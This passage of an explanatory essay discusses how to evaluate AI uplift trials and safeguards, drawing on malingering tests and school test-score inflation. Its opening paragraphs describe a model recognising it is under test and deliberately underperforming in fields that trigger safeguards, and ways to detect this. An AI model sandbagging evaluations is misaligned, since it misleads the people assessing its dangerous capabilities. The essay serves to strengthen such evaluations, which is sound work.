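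An uplift trial is somewhat harder for a model to detect as a test, because the requests come from many real people working in their own way over hours or weeks. But these people are all working on the same unusual task, and a model might detect that too. One check is to compare the model's benchmark scores across subjects, since METR notes that these tend to rise and fall together. A model that did well in neighbouring fields but badly in the one that triggers safeguards would deserve a closer look. The gap could also have an innocent cause, because developers sometimes remove dangerous material from training data and the model then lacks that knowledge.

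Psychologists have a much older method for detecting people who fake poor performance, for example to win compensation for a brain injury. In a typical test, the examiner shows someone 50 pictures, then 50 pairs that each contain one of those pictures and a new one, and asks which picture in each pair they saw before. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses will get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score of 15 or fewer only about once in 300 attempts, so the best explanation for such a score is that the person recognised many of the pictures and chose the wrong ones on purpose.

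This inference is strong, but it shows only that the person knew the answers, not why they avoided them. It also misses anyone who fakes moderately, since a score of 30 is consistent with a poor memory. So psychologists often use a higher cut-off, based on the scores of patients with genuine injuries. This catches more people who are faking, but it also leads psychologists to wrongly suspect some people whose memory is unusually bad.

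The inference is even weaker for AI systems. A model can score below chance on multiple-choice questions without intending to fail, because the wrong options are designed to be tempting or because it has misunderstood how to mark its answer. The method also needs a known chance score, which doesn't exist for tasks such as writing a plan or growing cells. A below-chance score is a good reason to investigate, but a score at or above chance provides almost no reassurance.

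### Which remedies work

Preregistration means recording the main outcome, the control condition, the sample size and the analysis before the trial begins. A team that has done this can't switch to a more convenient outcome afterwards, and there is a record of the trial even if its results are never published. If the plan is sensitive, the team can lodge a sealed copy with an outside body. Readers still need to check when a study was registered. The registry entry for *Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, 2018) shows that the team registered its experiment on paying students in December 2018, more than seven months after it had finished collecting the data. An entry made that late documents the study but doesn't prevent the team from choosing its outcome or analysis after seeing the data. Preregistration also doesn't fix a poor design. The team in the earlier example could have registered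 all of its convenient choices in advance and still had a 1% chance of finding a real effect.

Independent administration also deals with the design. In Texas, teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, whereas people with no stake in the result gave NAEP. Klein and colleagues found that between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the pupils' ethnic group, and by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. The tests differed in other ways too, so the contrast can't show how much the choice of administrator mattered. The reason for independent administration is that whoever runs the test should not gain from the score.

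METR suggests that AI companies could pool their money for uplift trials or that government AI safety institutes could run them. Timing is a serious obstacle because companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Developers launched four leading models during Active Site's trial. METR therefore proposes separate, in-depth trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests can be trusted. Outside researchers would still depend on developers for access to the models. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, but researchers who need a company's cooperation may be in a weak position to demand one.

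The most direct lesson from Kentucky is to use audit tasks, which matter most after a developer changes a model in response to a trial. Amazon, for instance, trained its model on the weaknesses the first test had found, then retested it with the same framework. A safeguard can fit the tested tasks too closely, much as a coached pupil learns the two patterns in the percentage questions.

To check for this, an outside team could write 20 tasks before the first trial and draw ten at random. The developer would see only those ten while building its safeguard, and the retest would use all 20. Because the draw was random, the two sets should show similar uplift before the safeguard is added. Suppose uplift is 20 percentage points on both sets before the safeguard, then falls to 3 points on the familiar tasks and 15 on the unseen ones. Measured on the familiar tasks alone, the safeguard would appear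 to remove 17 points of uplift, but it removed only 5 on the unseen tasks.

That gap would be hard to detect in a human trial. With 75 people per group for each set of tasks and success rates around 30%, the 12-point difference would have a margin of error of about 21 points. NAEP has a milder version of the same weakness. reardon and colleagues put the reliability of its two-year state trends at only 0.49, so even a well-run audit test can be misleading about a single state.

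Auditors can test the safeguard far more cheaply by sending requests to the model without any participants. If the safeguard blocked 95% of 500 familiar requests and 70% of 500 unseen ones, the margin of error on that 25-point gap would be only about 4 points. This would show how much gets through, but not how much it helps anyone. The requests would have to concern something the safeguard is meant to block. Active Site's tasks would be useless here because they were harmless, and a good safeguard should allow them.

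Reporting standards make the other problems easier to see. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they answered multiple-choice questions or did an intensive planning exercise. In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. Under STREAM, developers should report how they built and scored a test, how they got the best performance from the model, what they compared it with and how they interpreted the result. Gupta and colleagues note that STREAM's creators found no model report that met its criteria. A developer can follow such a standard fully and still run a weak study, but readers could then tell that it was weak.

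### Keeping tasks secret while letting others check them

Audit tasks work only if the developer hasn't seen them, but keeping them secret limits outside scrutiny. Texas released its questions after each round, and new versions of the test closely resembled the old ones, so schools could use the released questions for coaching. In chemical and biological studies, the tasks may also contain information that would help an attacker. But if only the testing organisation can see a task, outsiders can't point out that it was impossibly hard or had little to do with the threat.

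One proposal for schools is to build a bank of questions so large that a pupil who prepared for all of them would have learned the subject. Koretz warns that the questions have to cover neglected topics as well as different ways of asking about familiar ones, and that test designers first need to agree on what they are trying to measure. A public bank could work for harmless laboratory skills, but it would be a poor idea for tasks that test a safeguard, because those have to resemble dangerous requests.

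Paskov and colleagues report a compromise in which different readers get different amounts of detail. The public could see the kind of task, the time allowed, the tools each group had, and how many people tried and how many succeeded. Vetted specialists with no tie to the developer could read the tasks and judge whether they were too hard, too easy or irrelevant. The developer would see a task only after it had been replaced and would no longer be used for audits. The public would have to trust the specialists, so the specialists should publish their verdict on the tasks even when the tasks must stay secret.
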